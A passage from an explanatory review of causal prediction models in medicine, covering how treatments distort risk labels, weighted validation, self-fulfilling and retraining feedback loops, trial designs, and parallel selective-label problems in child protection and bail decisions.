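The Treatment Offset Model sets the effect of the drugs to a fixed value, as Xu and colleagues did for statins. At Jane's first visit, it gives sensible estimates of her risk: 17.3% without the drugs and 12.8% with them. Three months later the drugs have lowered her blood pressure to 120, and the doctor enters the new reading. The model now estimates her risk on the drugs as 11.1%, because it counts their benefit once for taking them and again for the lower blood pressure.

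The Unexposed Mediator Model prevents the double counting by always using the blood pressure from before treatment, which is 140 for Jane. Her two risks then stay the same at the second visit. This approach becomes impractical when several treatments each affect several measurements.

The Modifiable Risk Factor Model represents every treatment by its effect on blood pressure, body mass index and cholesterol. Each extra unit of blood pressure raises the rate of cardiovascular events by 2.5%. The doctor can therefore use the model to estimate the effect of a diet as well as a drug. For example, losing five points of body mass index would lower Jane's risk from 18.7% to 16.9%. The model assumes that a given fall in blood pressure has the same effect on risk however a person achieves it.

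The Two-Component Model uses a mostly ordinary prediction at the first visit and applies causal effects only to later changes. The first prediction is more accurate because it can fit the data freely. But every later prediction depends on the readings from the first visit, which may have happened at an arbitrary time and at another practice.

| Model | Jane's risk without blood-pressure drugs | Jane's risk with them | Average calibration error |
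|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3% | 17.7% | 0.1 points |
| Treatment Offset | 17.3% | 12.8% | 0.1 points |
| Unexposed Mediator | 17.5% | 13.0% | 0.1 points |
| Modifiable Risk Factor | 18.7% | 12.0% | 0.5 points |
| Two-Component | 16.9% | 10.7% | 0.1 points |

For the last two models, the figures with drugs assume that Jane's blood pressure falls to 120. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed risk, in percentage points. An error of 0.5 points is small partly because half of the people were under about 35 and had very low risks. For the tenth of people with the largest gaps, the Modifiable Risk Factor Model was off by at least 1.4 points.

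The causal models' good calibration does not show that their treatment effects are right. Nobody could observe what would have happened to treated patients without treatment, so the researchers adjusted the recorded event times using the same effects they had built into the models. Xu and colleagues tested their statin model in a similar way. For example, if statins cut a constant event rate by a quarter, and a man starts them after four years and has a heart attack after eight, the adjustment moves his heart attack to seven years. If the assumed effect were wrong, the error would enter both the predictions and the adjusted event times, so they could still agree.

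The 2026 team also tried a check that didn't reuse those effects, weighting patients who had kept to one treatment plan. By this check, the Two-Component Model was miscalibrated in the same direction for women and men. But this check was also unreliable. A few people had very large weights, which left a small effective sample. When the researchers used the same method to estimate treatment effects from the records of four million people, the effects were the reverse of those established in trials. They suspect that unrecorded differences between patients were responsible.

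### When patients may die of something else first

A man who dies of heart disease can't go on to develop metastatic prostate cancer. His death is a competing event, and a treatment that changes how often such deaths occur also changes the risk of metastatic cancer. Zugna and colleagues accounted for this with the g-formula, a version of outcome modelling that works forward through time.

They divided five years into months. For each month they fitted one model for the chance of metastasis and another for the chance of dying from something else, given a man's features and whether he had had surgery. They then set surgery to "no" for everyone and simulated the months in order, using the modelled probabilities to draw at random whether each man developed metastases, died or continued to the next month. They simulated ten men for every real one to reduce random noise. Finally, they refitted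 the prediction model to the simulated men.

The refitted model moved 11.6% of the real patients into a different five-point band of metastasis risk, 7.1% to a higher band and 4.5% to a lower one. It raised the predicted risk of dying from other causes for 53.2% of them. As a check, Zugna and colleagues simulated the care the men had actually received and obtained about the same number of metastases as in the records. This suggests that their equations fitted the data. The check can't show whether surgeons had chosen healthier men, which the researchers accept as a likely reason for the large rise in deaths from other causes.

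The published margins of error also leave out uncertainty about the effect of surgery. The refitted model's AUC of 0.84 has a 95% range of 0.82 to 0.85, which seems very precise for a study with 48 metastases. The range was calculated taking the simulated population as given, but the estimated effect of surgery on metastasis ran from a 68% reduction in the rate to a 29% increase.

### Risk or benefit?

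Some people object that untreated risk is the wrong target because doctors need to know a treatment's benefit, $r_0 - r_1$, when deciding whether to give it. Suppose an intensive care bed would cut one patient's risk of death from 40% to 36% and another's from 20% to 5%. A hospital that ranks patients by untreated risk will give the bed to the first patient, although the second would benefit almost four times as much.

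The reply is that untreated risk is enough when a treatment cuts everyone's risk by about the same proportion $k$. The benefit is then $k r_0$, and ranking patients by untreated risk also ranks them by benefit. If a treatment is worth its costs and side effects only when it lowers risk by at least $c$, the rule becomes

$$k r_0 > c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad r_0 > \frac{c}{k}$$

Estimating everyone's risk under the same stated treatment justifies using a single threshold. If statins cut risk by 25%, treating people whose ten-year risk is above 10% means treating those whose risk would fall by at least 2.5 percentage points. At the threshold, this prevents one event for every 40 people who take the drug for ten years. The calculation requires the risk without statins. A score that already includes the effect of later statin use underestimates that risk, so patients must stand to benefit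 by more than 2.5 points before they reach the same 10% threshold.

When a treatment's relative effect varies a lot between patients, the objection is right, and the developer should estimate risk both with and without treatment. *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference* describes subtracting a model's prediction with treatment from its prediction without it, and states that the result is valid only if the developer has dealt with confounding. For example, if doctors give a drug only to mild cases, the difference will make the drug look more effective than it is. The positivity requirement is also stricter, because every kind of patient must have had some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of going without it.

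Randomized trials avoid the confounding. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* explains how to fit a model to trial data and report the difference between each patient's predicted risks with and without treatment. But van Geloven, Keogh and their co-authors note that trials are often small and have strict entry rules. The difference between two estimates also contains the errors of both. With only 25 severe patients at home, the standard error of their estimated untreated risk is about ten percentage points, and that uncertainty carries over into the estimated benefit of admitting them.

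Whether a hospital ranks patients by untreated risk or by the benefit of admission matters most when beds are short and some patients are too ill to be helped. In the original invented hospital, admission would lower the risk of patients with asthma by 19 percentage points, from 25% to 6%, and that of the other patients by 7 points, from 12% to 5%. The hospital would admit the patients with asthma first under either ranking.

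## Testing a model before use and after it has changed care

Developers need to know whether a model's estimates of untreated risk are accurate, and hospitals need to know whether acting on them will help patients. The usual test, which compares predictions with the outcomes of held-out patients, can't establish either. Many of those patients were treated, so their records don't show what the model predicts, which is what would have happened without treatment. The test also takes place before the model has changed anyone's care, so it can't measure the effect of that change.

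Developers have often not tested how well their models predict risk under a stated treatment. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, cite a review of 13 studies that made such predictions. None of the 13 had assessed how well the predictions performed.

### Testing predictions of untreated risk

The usual test can favour the wrong model. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, showed this with simulated patients, about half of whom received a treatment that lowered a numerical outcome by 3 units. One model ignored the treatment, and another used weighting to predict what the outcome would be without treatment. The table gives each model's average squared error over 10,000 simulations; lower is better.

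| Model | Usual test | Weighted test | True error if nobody receives treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores treatment | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Predicts the untreated outcome | 5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A developer who relied on the usual test would have chosen the model that ignored treatment, although its true error was more than three times as large.

The weighted test uses the method described earlier for estimating untreated risk, applied to the test data. Keogh and van Geloven present a version for outcomes that take time to occur.

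1. Choose the treatment plan that the predictions assume, such as "no transplant in the next three years".
2. Use the model to predict every test patient's risk under that plan.
3. Follow each patient only until they depart from the plan.
4. Weight the patients who remain so that they represent the whole test group.
5. Compare the weighted outcomes with the predictions.

The developer has to estimate the weights from the test data, because doctors may choose patients for treatment differently there than in the data used to build the model.

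For a single decision such as admission, let $\hat r_0(X_i)$ be the predicted untreated risk of patient $i$ and $w_i$ the patient's weight. Calibration then compares the weighted death rate among untreated patients with the average prediction for all $n$ patients:

$$\frac{\text{observed}}{\text{predicted}} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,T_i=0} w_i Y_i \Big/ \sum_{i:\,T_i=0} w_i}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat r_0(X_i)}$$

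The AUC still compares pairs of patients, one who died and one who survived, but each pair counts in proportion to the product of its two weights:

$$\text{AUC}_0 = \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\, Y_i(1-Y_j)\,\mathbf{1}[\hat r_0(X_i) > \hat r_0(X_j)]}{\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\, Y_i(1-Y_j)}$$

Both sums run over untreated patients only, and a pair with equal scores counts as half correct.

The 1,000 asthma patients in the weighting example show the difference. Half were mild cases with a 10% risk of death if untreated, and half were severe cases with a 40% risk. Doctors sent home 100 mild and 25 severe patients, and ten from each group died. Suppose admission cut the risk for the other 875 patients by 76%. The hospital has two correct scores for untreated risk. A nurse uses the first before any tests, and it gives every patient 25%. A doctor uses the second once the severity is known, and it gives mild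 patients 10% and severe patients 40%.

| Patients in the test | Death rate | Observed ÷ predicted, nurse's score | AUC, doctor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 7.5% | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| The 125 sent home, unweighted | 16% | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| The 125 sent home, weighted | 25% | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Only the weighted test finds that the nurse's score is correct.

The weighted test needs the same three conditions as the model: no unmeasured confounding, positivity and a well-defined treatment. The test data must therefore include the model's features, everything else that influenced treatment, and the dates when treatment started and stopped. The equation that predicts who gets treated must also be right. Boyer and colleagues offer some protection against errors in that equation by combining the weights with a second equation, which predicts the outcome. In another simulation, the true AUC was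 0.784 and the usual test gave 0.742. When the treatment equation was wrong, weighting alone gave 0.762 and the combined method gave 0.782. The combined method was biased when both equations were wrong.

The weighted test can still be useful when these conditions fail. Keogh and van Geloven deliberately violated them in some of their simulations and compared the weighted results with those from dropping patients who had left the plan. The weighted results were closer to the truth in 58 of 64 comparisons.

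Real data give less clear results. Boyer and colleagues took 4,149 American adults who had not used statins and had no cardiovascular disease, and built two models of ten-year risk. The first ignored later statin use, and the second predicted risk without statins. On the usual test their AUCs were almost equal, at 0.710 and 0.708. Three methods of estimating the AUC in a population without statins all favoured the second model, but their estimates for it varied, at 0.727, 0.751 and 0.778. Boyer and colleagues take this disagreement as a sign that at least one of the supporting equations was wrong. The difference between the two models was also small compared with the uncertainty. The calibration results are more useful. The first model generally underestimated risk without statins, as expected when some people start taking them during follow-up.

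Keogh and van Geloven applied their test to 43,190 people who joined the American waiting list for a liver transplant. They predicted each person's risk of dying, or of becoming too ill to stay on the list, within three years.

| | No transplant | Transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 54.1% | 11.7% |
| Observed ÷ predicted | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| C index | 0.749 | 0.561 |

The model's average predictions are close to the weighted outcomes under both plans. But its predictions barely distinguish which patients will do badly after a transplant, so a surgeon comparing two candidates would learn much more about their risk without a transplant than with one. The test patients came from the same registry as the patients used to build the model. If surgeons choose healthier candidates for reasons that the registry leaves out, both the model and its test will contain the error, and the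 predictions may still match the test results.

### A model that does harm and keeps its AUC

Even correct predictions can worsen care if a hospital uses them to treat the wrong people. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) worked out when this can happen without the AUC falling. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once a hospital acts on its predictions, and harmful if some group of patients then does worse than before.

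Their example is radiotherapy for people with terminal cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital that used to give it to everyone decides to keep it for patients likely to live longest. A model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to radiation and they were the patients it was helping.

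Van Amsterdam and colleagues give no figures for this example, so the ones below are invented. There are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy has no effect on slow-growing tumours.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing | 60% | 60% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing | 40% | 20% |
| Deaths among 200 patients | 100 | 120 |
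| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

For a model with one yes-or-no feature, the AUC is the average of two shares: the share of survivors whom the model rated as likely to survive, and the share of those who died whom it rated as unlikely to survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues use this formula in their proof. Before the change, both shares are 60%, so the AUC is 0.60. Afterwards, the model rates 60 of the 80 survivors as likely to survive and 80 of the 120 patients who died as unlikely to survive, so the AUC rises to 0.71. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would think the model had improved, even though 20 more patients had died.

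The mathematical result covers a simple setting in which the model has one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. If treatment never does harm and the hospital now treats only patients the model predicts will do well, the model's AUC can't fall. This holds however well or badly the model performed on past records. Whether patients end up better or worse off depends on whether the hospital used to treat everyone or no one.

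| Whom the model selects for treatment | Care before the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good predicted outcome | Everyone treated | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with a good predicted outcome | No one treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Everyone treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | No one treated | Harm | Benefit |

The pneumonia project's plan resembles the third row, because every patient in its main database had been in hospital and the model would have reserved admission for those at high risk. If hospital care protected patients with asthma, sending them home would have proved the prediction wrong. In the invented hospital with 1,000 patients from each group, the AUC would fall from 0.54 to 0.30 once doctors sent everyone with asthma home and admitted everyone else. Monitoring would reveal that mistake, but only after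 patients had died and only if the hospital found out about deaths at home.

Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, and real models have many features. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for judging whether a model that a hospital has already adopted without a proper test may have done harm. They don't recommend it for testing new models. In their numerical experiments, harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUC without extreme treatment effects.

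Calibration gives a clearer warning. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of those patients survive after the change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be well calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it only if nobody's treatment changed, or only the treatment of people it doesn't affect. They conclude that a model whose calibration never changes is useless for treatment decisions.

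This applies to models that predict risk under past care. If a model correctly predicts risk without treatment, its predictions stay correct however often doctors treat patients, although a hospital needs the weighted test to confirm this. A change in calibration also doesn't show whether patients were helped or harmed. If the developer responds to the change by retraining the radiotherapy model, the new model will predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours. That prediction will match the new records and seem to justify withholding radiotherapy.

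### Withdrawing life support

Self-fulfilling predictions are most serious for patients in a coma. If doctors predict that a patient won't recover, they may withdraw life support, and the patient dies. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) examines not only the risk that a wrong prediction leads to a death, but also how medical knowledge is affected when nobody can discover the error.

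Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients won't recover, and ten of them would have recovered with continued treatment. If doctors withdraw life support from all 100, all of them die, and an ordinary test would count every prediction as correct. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome, as for those ten patients, from predictions that change only how it comes about, as for the other 90. It covers both kinds because they create the same obstacle to learning, which is that a doctor who reads the files afterwards can't tell the ten from the 90.

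If doctors always withdraw life support after a poor prediction, weighting can't estimate how those patients would have fared with continued support, because none of them received it. In the cardiac arrest data that Shen and colleagues studied, more than half of the patients had no observed outcome under continued support.

Retraining can make the problem worse. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give a hypothetical example in which a hospital withholds ECMO, a machine that takes over from the heart and lungs, from patients whose chance of survival is below 10%. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts 9% survival for people with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so none of them receives ECMO for the next five years. They die, and the retrained model predicts 0% survival. If the machines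 improve in the meantime, nobody will find out that these patients could now benefit.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. It also suggests looking for cases in which doctors had no access to a model's prediction, or continued treatment even though the model predicted a poor outcome. This could help, but doctors who continue treatment against a prediction probably have a reason, such as a sign of recovery that isn't in the records. Those patients may do better than the others would have done if treated for as long, and a model trained mainly on them would be too optimistic.

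### When prevention looks like failure

A model's warning can also lead doctors to give effective treatment that prevents the predicted event, which makes the prediction look like a false alarm. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh described this problem in their 2019 paper *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*. Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate it with a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors who see a warning give fluids and hydrocortisone, and many of the patients stay stable. Anyone who later checks the model finds fewer cases than it predicted and may conclude that it overestimates risk.

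In this invented example, a ward has 1,000 high-risk patients and 1,000 low-risk patients. Without early treatment, 30% of the high-risk group and 5% of the low-risk group will deteriorate. Early treatment cuts the risk by two-thirds, but nobody receives it before the hospital starts using the model. The hospital then treats anyone with a predicted risk above 20% and retrains the model on the latest records after each round.

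| Round | Prediction for high-risk patients | Early treatment? | High-risk patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Yes | 100 |
| 2 | 10% | No | 300 |
| 3 | 30% | Yes | 100 |

In the first round, using the model prevents 200 cases. But its AUC falls from 0.72 to 0.59 because the high-risk patients now do nearly as well as the rest, and it seems to overestimate their risk threefold. Retraining corrects this apparent error by lowering their predicted risk, so the hospital stops the treatment that was working. In the second round, 300 patients deteriorate, and retraining raises the predicted risk back to 30%.

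Real changes would be less abrupt because doctors don't follow every warning and developers often combine new records with old ones. A model trained on the combined records would predict a risk between 10% and 30%, depending on how many records came from each period. That prediction would not match the risk under either kind of care.

A fall in accuracy is therefore hard to interpret. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that a 2021 study found poor results for a widely used sepsis model, but that a beneficial model could also produce a low AUC. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how often doctors follow a model's advice, since poor accuracy may be a sign of success if doctors act on the advice often and effectively. If doctors ignored nearly all the warnings, prevention can't explain the poor accuracy.

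### Measuring the gap between predicted and observed outcomes

*Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (Meijerink, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2026) explains when a hospital can validly measure its success by subtracting the outcomes it observed from those the model predicted. The paper's example uses synthetic data based on a Dutch comparison of two kinds of radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. Proton therapy can deliver less radiation to healthy tissue than the usual photon therapy, and the hope is that fewer patients will have trouble swallowing six months later.

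A model fitted to 750 patients who had photon therapy was applied to a later group of 93 who had proton therapy. It predicted that 47% of the later group would have had trouble swallowing with photons, while 25% had trouble with protons. The estimated effect of proton therapy is a reduction of 22 percentage points, with a 95% range of 13 to 31.

Meijerink and colleagues list five conditions that are together enough for this to be a fair estimate.

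- Patients with the same features would have had the same risk under the old treatment in both periods.
- Among patients with the same features, those selected for the new treatment would not have done better or worse than the others under the old one.
- Each patient's recorded outcome is the outcome of the treatment as defined.
- The earlier data include patients like those who now get the new treatment.
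- The model's equation has the right form.

Meijerink and colleagues describe ways their own example could fail. If doctors also became better at planning photon treatment over the years, the old model would overestimate the risk with photons and make protons look too good. The model leaves out how far the cancer has spread to the lymph nodes, which could make protons look worse than they are.

The same cautions apply to the invented ward, where the fall from 30% to 10% measures the effect of early treatment only if nothing else improved. If the hospital had hired more nurses in the same month, the calculation would include their effect in the model's.

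### Keeping the information that retraining needs

To retrain a model safely, a hospital first needs to record what doctors did. For each prediction, it needs to save the score, the model version, whether a doctor saw the score, what treatment followed, and when. Suppose doctors in the invented ward act on only 60% of the warnings. Then 18% of the high-risk group deteriorate, and a model retrained on the outcomes alone will put the whole group below the 20% threshold. With the treatment recorded, the developer can see that 10% of treated patients deteriorated, compared with 30% of untreated patients. But if doctors ignored warnings for patients who looked well, the 30% would underestimate the whole group's risk without treatment, and the records alone might not reveal this.

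To keep treatment prompted by the model from distorting the outcomes used to check and retrain it, a hospital can choose a share of patients at random and hide their scores from doctors. If it held out 100 of the 1,000 high-risk patients, about 30 of them would deteriorate. The estimated risk of 30% would have a 95% range of about 21% to 39%, so even the low end would be just above the threshold. With early treatment, only ten of the 100 would have deteriorated, so each round would lead to about 20 extra cases. That harm is easier to defend while nobody knows whether the model helps than after a trial has found that it does. The held-out group also shows the risk under ordinary care, which equals the untreated risk only if doctors wouldn't give the treatment without seeing the score.

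Modelling the treatment's effect puts no additional patients at risk. If a trial had found that early treatment cuts risk by two-thirds, the developer could divide the observed 10% by one-third and recover the original 30%. If the developer assumed a cut of only a half, the result would be 20%, and nobody in the group would be above the threshold. The developer cannot estimate the effect from the ward's own records if every high-risk patient is treated. A hospital that always follows its model therefore needs outside evidence to keep the model correct, unless it withholds model-guided treatment from some patients.

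Balcarcel and colleagues favour models that predict risk under a stated treatment when the data allow it, and rank models that ignore treatment last. They accept that a model that ignores treatment may be good enough if nobody uses it to choose treatments. They also support regular updating, because patients and practices change, but warn that updates can introduce new errors and that good guidance on them is scarce. The methods work best together. All of them require treatment records, and even a small held-out group can test whether the assumed effect of treatment is right.

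### Trials of using a model

None of these methods fully shows whether patients are better off when doctors use the model. A cluster-randomised trial can, by randomly assigning whole wards, hospitals or teams to use the model or not and comparing their patients' outcomes. Assigning individual patients would be less reliable, because a doctor who learns from the scores of some patients may treat the others differently too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call the cluster trial the best experiment for showing that a model is safe to use. Comparing one hospital before and after adoption is weaker, since other policies and patients' general health may have changed meanwhile.

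Such a trial measures the whole chain of events, including cases where doctors ignore the score or act on it too late. If hospitals adopt other changes along with the model, the trial measures the combined effect of the model and those changes. This happened in the trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients mentioned earlier, which Marrie and colleagues published in 2000. It tested a treatment pathway that combined a prediction rule to guide admission with the antibiotic levofloxacin and practice guidelines, although Cooper and colleagues later summed it up as a test of giving doctors a model's output. Hospitals that followed the pathway used fewer resources than hospitals that did not, without harming patients. The result supports the pathway as a whole, but it can't show how much of the saving came from the prediction rule.

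A finding of "without harming patients" can rule out only harm large enough for the trial to detect. If a trial of that size divided its patients evenly and about a tenth of them died, the margin of error for the difference in death rates would be nearly three percentage points in either direction. For a group that made up a tenth of the patients, as asthma patients do in the invented hospital, it would be about nine points. Cluster assignment would widen the margin further, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. A trial could therefore miss a serious danger to a small group. The treatment counts described earlier can identify such groups in advance, so that researchers can recruit enough of these patients or watch them more closely.

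Trials are also slow and expensive, and Balcarcel and colleagues note that a model may be out of date by the time one ends. A regression-discontinuity study is a cheaper alternative for hospitals that act on a fixed threshold. If everyone with a risk of at least 10% joins a prevention programme, patients at 9.9% and 10.1% should be nearly identical except that only the second group joins. A sudden difference in their outcomes is then the effect of the programme at the threshold $c$:

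$$\lim_{r \downarrow c} E[Y \mid R=r] - \lim_{r \uparrow c} E[Y \mid R=r]$$

where $R$ is the risk score. The usual method assumes that the model and threshold stay the same. When a hospital updates them using earlier patients' outcomes, the treatment of one patient affects the score of the next, and two people with the same score on different dates may not be comparable. Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models*, propose a solution. They calculate the score that each patient would have received under every version of the model and threshold, and compare patients whose whole sets of scores are similar.

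The method was tested on simulated visits to a clinic that refers people at high cardiovascular risk to a prevention programme. The referral threshold began at 10%. After the first 400 patients, the clinic adjusted it every 100 patients to refer 30% of patients, and the threshold settled near 18%. At that final threshold, the method estimated that a referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points, with a 95% range of 19.3 to 28.8. The true effect in the simulation was 24.7 points.

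The method has no results from a real hospital yet. It depends on staff following the threshold strictly, and it measures the benefit of treatment only for patients who score near that threshold. A high-risk patient whom the model scores at 2% is too far from the threshold to affect the result. A separate analysis of patients with asthma who scored near the threshold could show whether admission was saving them. A sharp drop in deaths just above the threshold would mean that it was, and that patients just below the threshold needed admission too.

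### What reporting standards ask for

Readers of a published study can check these points only if the researchers report them. TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for papers on prediction models, includes items on defining the outcome and, where relevant, describing the treatments patients received. PROBAST+AI, a tool for judging the risk of bias in such studies, includes questions about how the outcome was defined and measured. Both help a reader find out what the label was, but a clearly defined and carefully measured label can still be the wrong one for a decision. The 1997 pneumonia study had a precisely defined outcome, but everyone in the data had received hospital care.

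Balcarcel and colleagues criticise TRIPOD+AI because it doesn't require researchers to report how a model's predictions, and the treatments that follow, might affect its later performance. Van Amsterdam and colleagues make a similar criticism of regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency both recommend monitoring models after they enter use, but they concentrate on whether the predictions remain accurate. If accuracy were the only test, the invented radiotherapy model could pass on its AUC while patients died sooner, and the invented ward could withdraw a model that was preventing 200 cases in every round. A hospital that also tracked who received treatment, and how each group of patients fared, would have a better chance of noticing both problems.

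## The same problem in child protection and bail decisions

Child-protection agencies and courts also use risk scores to decide when to step in, and their past decisions affect the records much as treatment does in medicine. American agencies receive more than 4.1 million calls about child abuse and neglect each year. A call worker decides whether to "screen in" each call, which opens an investigation into the family, or screen it out. To decide, the worker needs to know how much danger the child would be in if nobody investigated.

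### Families whom an investigation helped

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) studied more than 30,000 calls to the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Each call had over 1,000 features, including the allegations, the worker's ratings of risk and danger, and county records on everyone involved. The label was whether someone referred the case to the hotline again within six months.

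An investigation can change that label. If it leads to help that makes the home safer, a second call becomes less likely, and the family looks low-risk in the records. Coston and colleagues trained one model on all the calls, as is usual. They trained a second model only on calls that workers had screened out, so it would predict the risk of another referral if nobody investigated. Weighting those calls to resemble the full set didn't improve the second model.

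They then tested both models in three ways. The usual test against recorded outcomes favoured the usual model. A test on screened-out calls alone found the two about equally good. The third test used every call and favoured the second model. For each family $i$ it computes

$$\hat r_0(X_i) + \frac{1-T_i}{P(T=0 \mid X_i)}\big(Y_i - \hat r_0(X_i)\big)$$

where $T=1$ means that the worker screened the call in and $\hat r_0$ is the second model's prediction. An investigated family counts at its predicted risk. For a screened-out family, the prediction is corrected by its error, weighted as in the earlier methods. Suppose the prediction is 20% and such calls had an even chance of being screened out. A family with another referral then counts as $0.2 + 0.8/0.5 = 1.8$, and one without as $0.2 - 0.2/0.5 = -0.2$. The individual values make no sense as risks, but their average over many families is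 right if either the predictions or the weights are right.

Coston and colleagues had first tried the tests on 100,000 simulated people, for whom they knew the true answer. The simulated intervention cut everyone's risk by 90%, and 55% of people received it. The average recorded risk was 17%, compared with 40% without the intervention. The wrong model scored best on the usual test again, and the third test came closest to the truth.

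For the real families, nobody knows what would have happened without an investigation, so the researchers also looked at what social workers did later. After an investigation, workers may offer a family services or, in the most serious cases, place the child outside the home. The second model gave higher scores to families who received stronger interventions. The usual model did the reverse, and classified more cases as high-risk among the calls that workers had screened out than in any other group.

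| | Usual model | Model of risk without investigation |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for predicting placement outside the home | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Placement cases found when half of all calls are screened in | Just over 50% | 73% |

Picking half the calls at random would also find half of the placement cases, so the usual model was almost useless for finding these children. But 0.62 is not a strong result either, and it measures agreement with social workers, whose early ratings were among the model's inputs. The usual model had the same inputs, so the ratings alone can't explain the difference between the two models.

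The result depends on the records containing whatever led workers to investigate. Coston and colleagues consider this plausible because the data cover most of what call screeners use. Guerdan and colleagues point out that a worker may also weigh details from the phone call that are not in the model's data. If workers investigated the families who sounded worst, even the second model would underestimate those families' risk, and the third test would have the same error.

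A second referral is also an imperfect measure of harm, because it happens only if someone notices a problem and calls. If a child moves into foster care, calls about the family may drop more because the child has left than because the home has improved. According to Guerdan and colleagues, researchers who interviewed or observed child-welfare workers in 2022 documented similar worries about what the label measured and what information the model lacked.

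### Checking fairness against the wrong outcome

Effective help can also make a sound model look unfair. Coston and colleagues illustrate this with a school that wants to tutor students who would otherwise fail an exam. Tutoring always works, but it clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Suppose there are 100 boys and 100 girls, and 30 of each would fail without a tutor. A perfect model flags those 60 students. All 30 flagged girls fail, but the 30 flagged boys receive tutoring and pass. In the records, the model appears to have wrongly flagged 30% of the boys who passed and none of the girls who passed.

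A developer who "corrects" this difference can further disadvantage the group that received less help in the past. In the simulated data, one group had received the intervention more often than the other (71% compared with 40%). Among people who would have had a bad outcome without help, the average predicted risk was 50% in both groups. The researchers then applied a standard adjustment that equalises error rates against recorded outcomes. The average fell to 42% in the group that had received help more often and to 36% in the other group.

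The same problem appeared in the Allegheny records, where workers were more likely to investigate calls about Black families. The model of risk without investigation looked poorly calibrated by race when compared with recorded outcomes, but it was well calibrated for both Black and white families under the third test.

This kind of fairness check is based on what would happen under a different decision, not on what would happen if the person belonged to a different race. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) argues that imagining a different race is a poor guide for child protection. A worker has to respond to the danger a child is actually in, even if the child would have been safer growing up as a member of another race.

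### Defendants whom judges never released

In bail decisions, some defendants' outcomes are missing altogether. Judges in the United States decide millions of times a year whether to jail a defendant before trial or release them. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a promising use for machine learning because the decision depends on predicting what the defendant would do if released. But the records show that behaviour only for defendants whom judges released. Nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date.

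*The Selective Labels Problem* names this difficulty and proposes a partial check called contraction, which uses differences between judges. Contraction works best when courts assign cases to judges at random, so that each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Here is an invented example with 1,000 defendants per judge.

1. A lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 135 miss court. A strict judge releases 700, of whom 84 miss court.
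2. The model ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk. All of their outcomes are known.
3. The researcher removes the 200 whom the model rates most risky, as if they had gone to jail. Suppose 85 of them missed court.
4. This leaves 700 released defendants, of whom 50 missed court, compared with the strict judge's 84.

The model appears to choose better than the strict judge at the same release rate. However, its result benefits from the lenient judge's earlier decisions to detain 100 defendants, perhaps for reasons that weren't in the file. Suppose that, working alone, the model would have released 60 of those 100. Its group of 700 would then include only 640 people with known outcomes. If 42 of these missed court, the total could be from 42 to 102, and comparing it with 84 wouldn't show whether the model chose better. The check also can't assess a policy that releases more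 people than the most lenient judge did.

Researchers are still working on better methods. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes how Ben-Michael and colleagues improved on the rules of thumb now used to evaluate systems with such gaps and applied their work to a real criminal justice setting.

Hospitals could run a similar check if patients see whichever doctor is on duty and some doctors admit far fewer patients than others. The pneumonia researchers could not have run this check with their main database, because it included no patients treated at home.

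### Altered outcomes and missing outcomes

When workers have investigated a family, the label records a real outcome, but that outcome followed a different decision from the one the worker is considering. For a jailed defendant, there is no outcome to record. A missing outcome is easier to notice than one that followed a different decision, unless a developer fills it in. Recording jailed defendants as having attended court repeats the asthma error, because the defendants judges thought most dangerous will look safest.

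Child-protection records can contain both problems. Earlier researchers had trained screening models to predict placement outside the home, which can be observed only if a worker opens an investigation. Coston and colleagues chose repeat referrals instead because these are recorded for every call.

Several of the medical remedies work for both kinds of outcome. Weighting and outcome modelling use data on the people whom the agency or court left alone, and both methods need the same conditions as in medicine. A randomly chosen group can also supply the missing information, although few courts would randomly release defendants whom judges agree are dangerous. A trial limited to defendants on whom judges disagree would be easier to justify.

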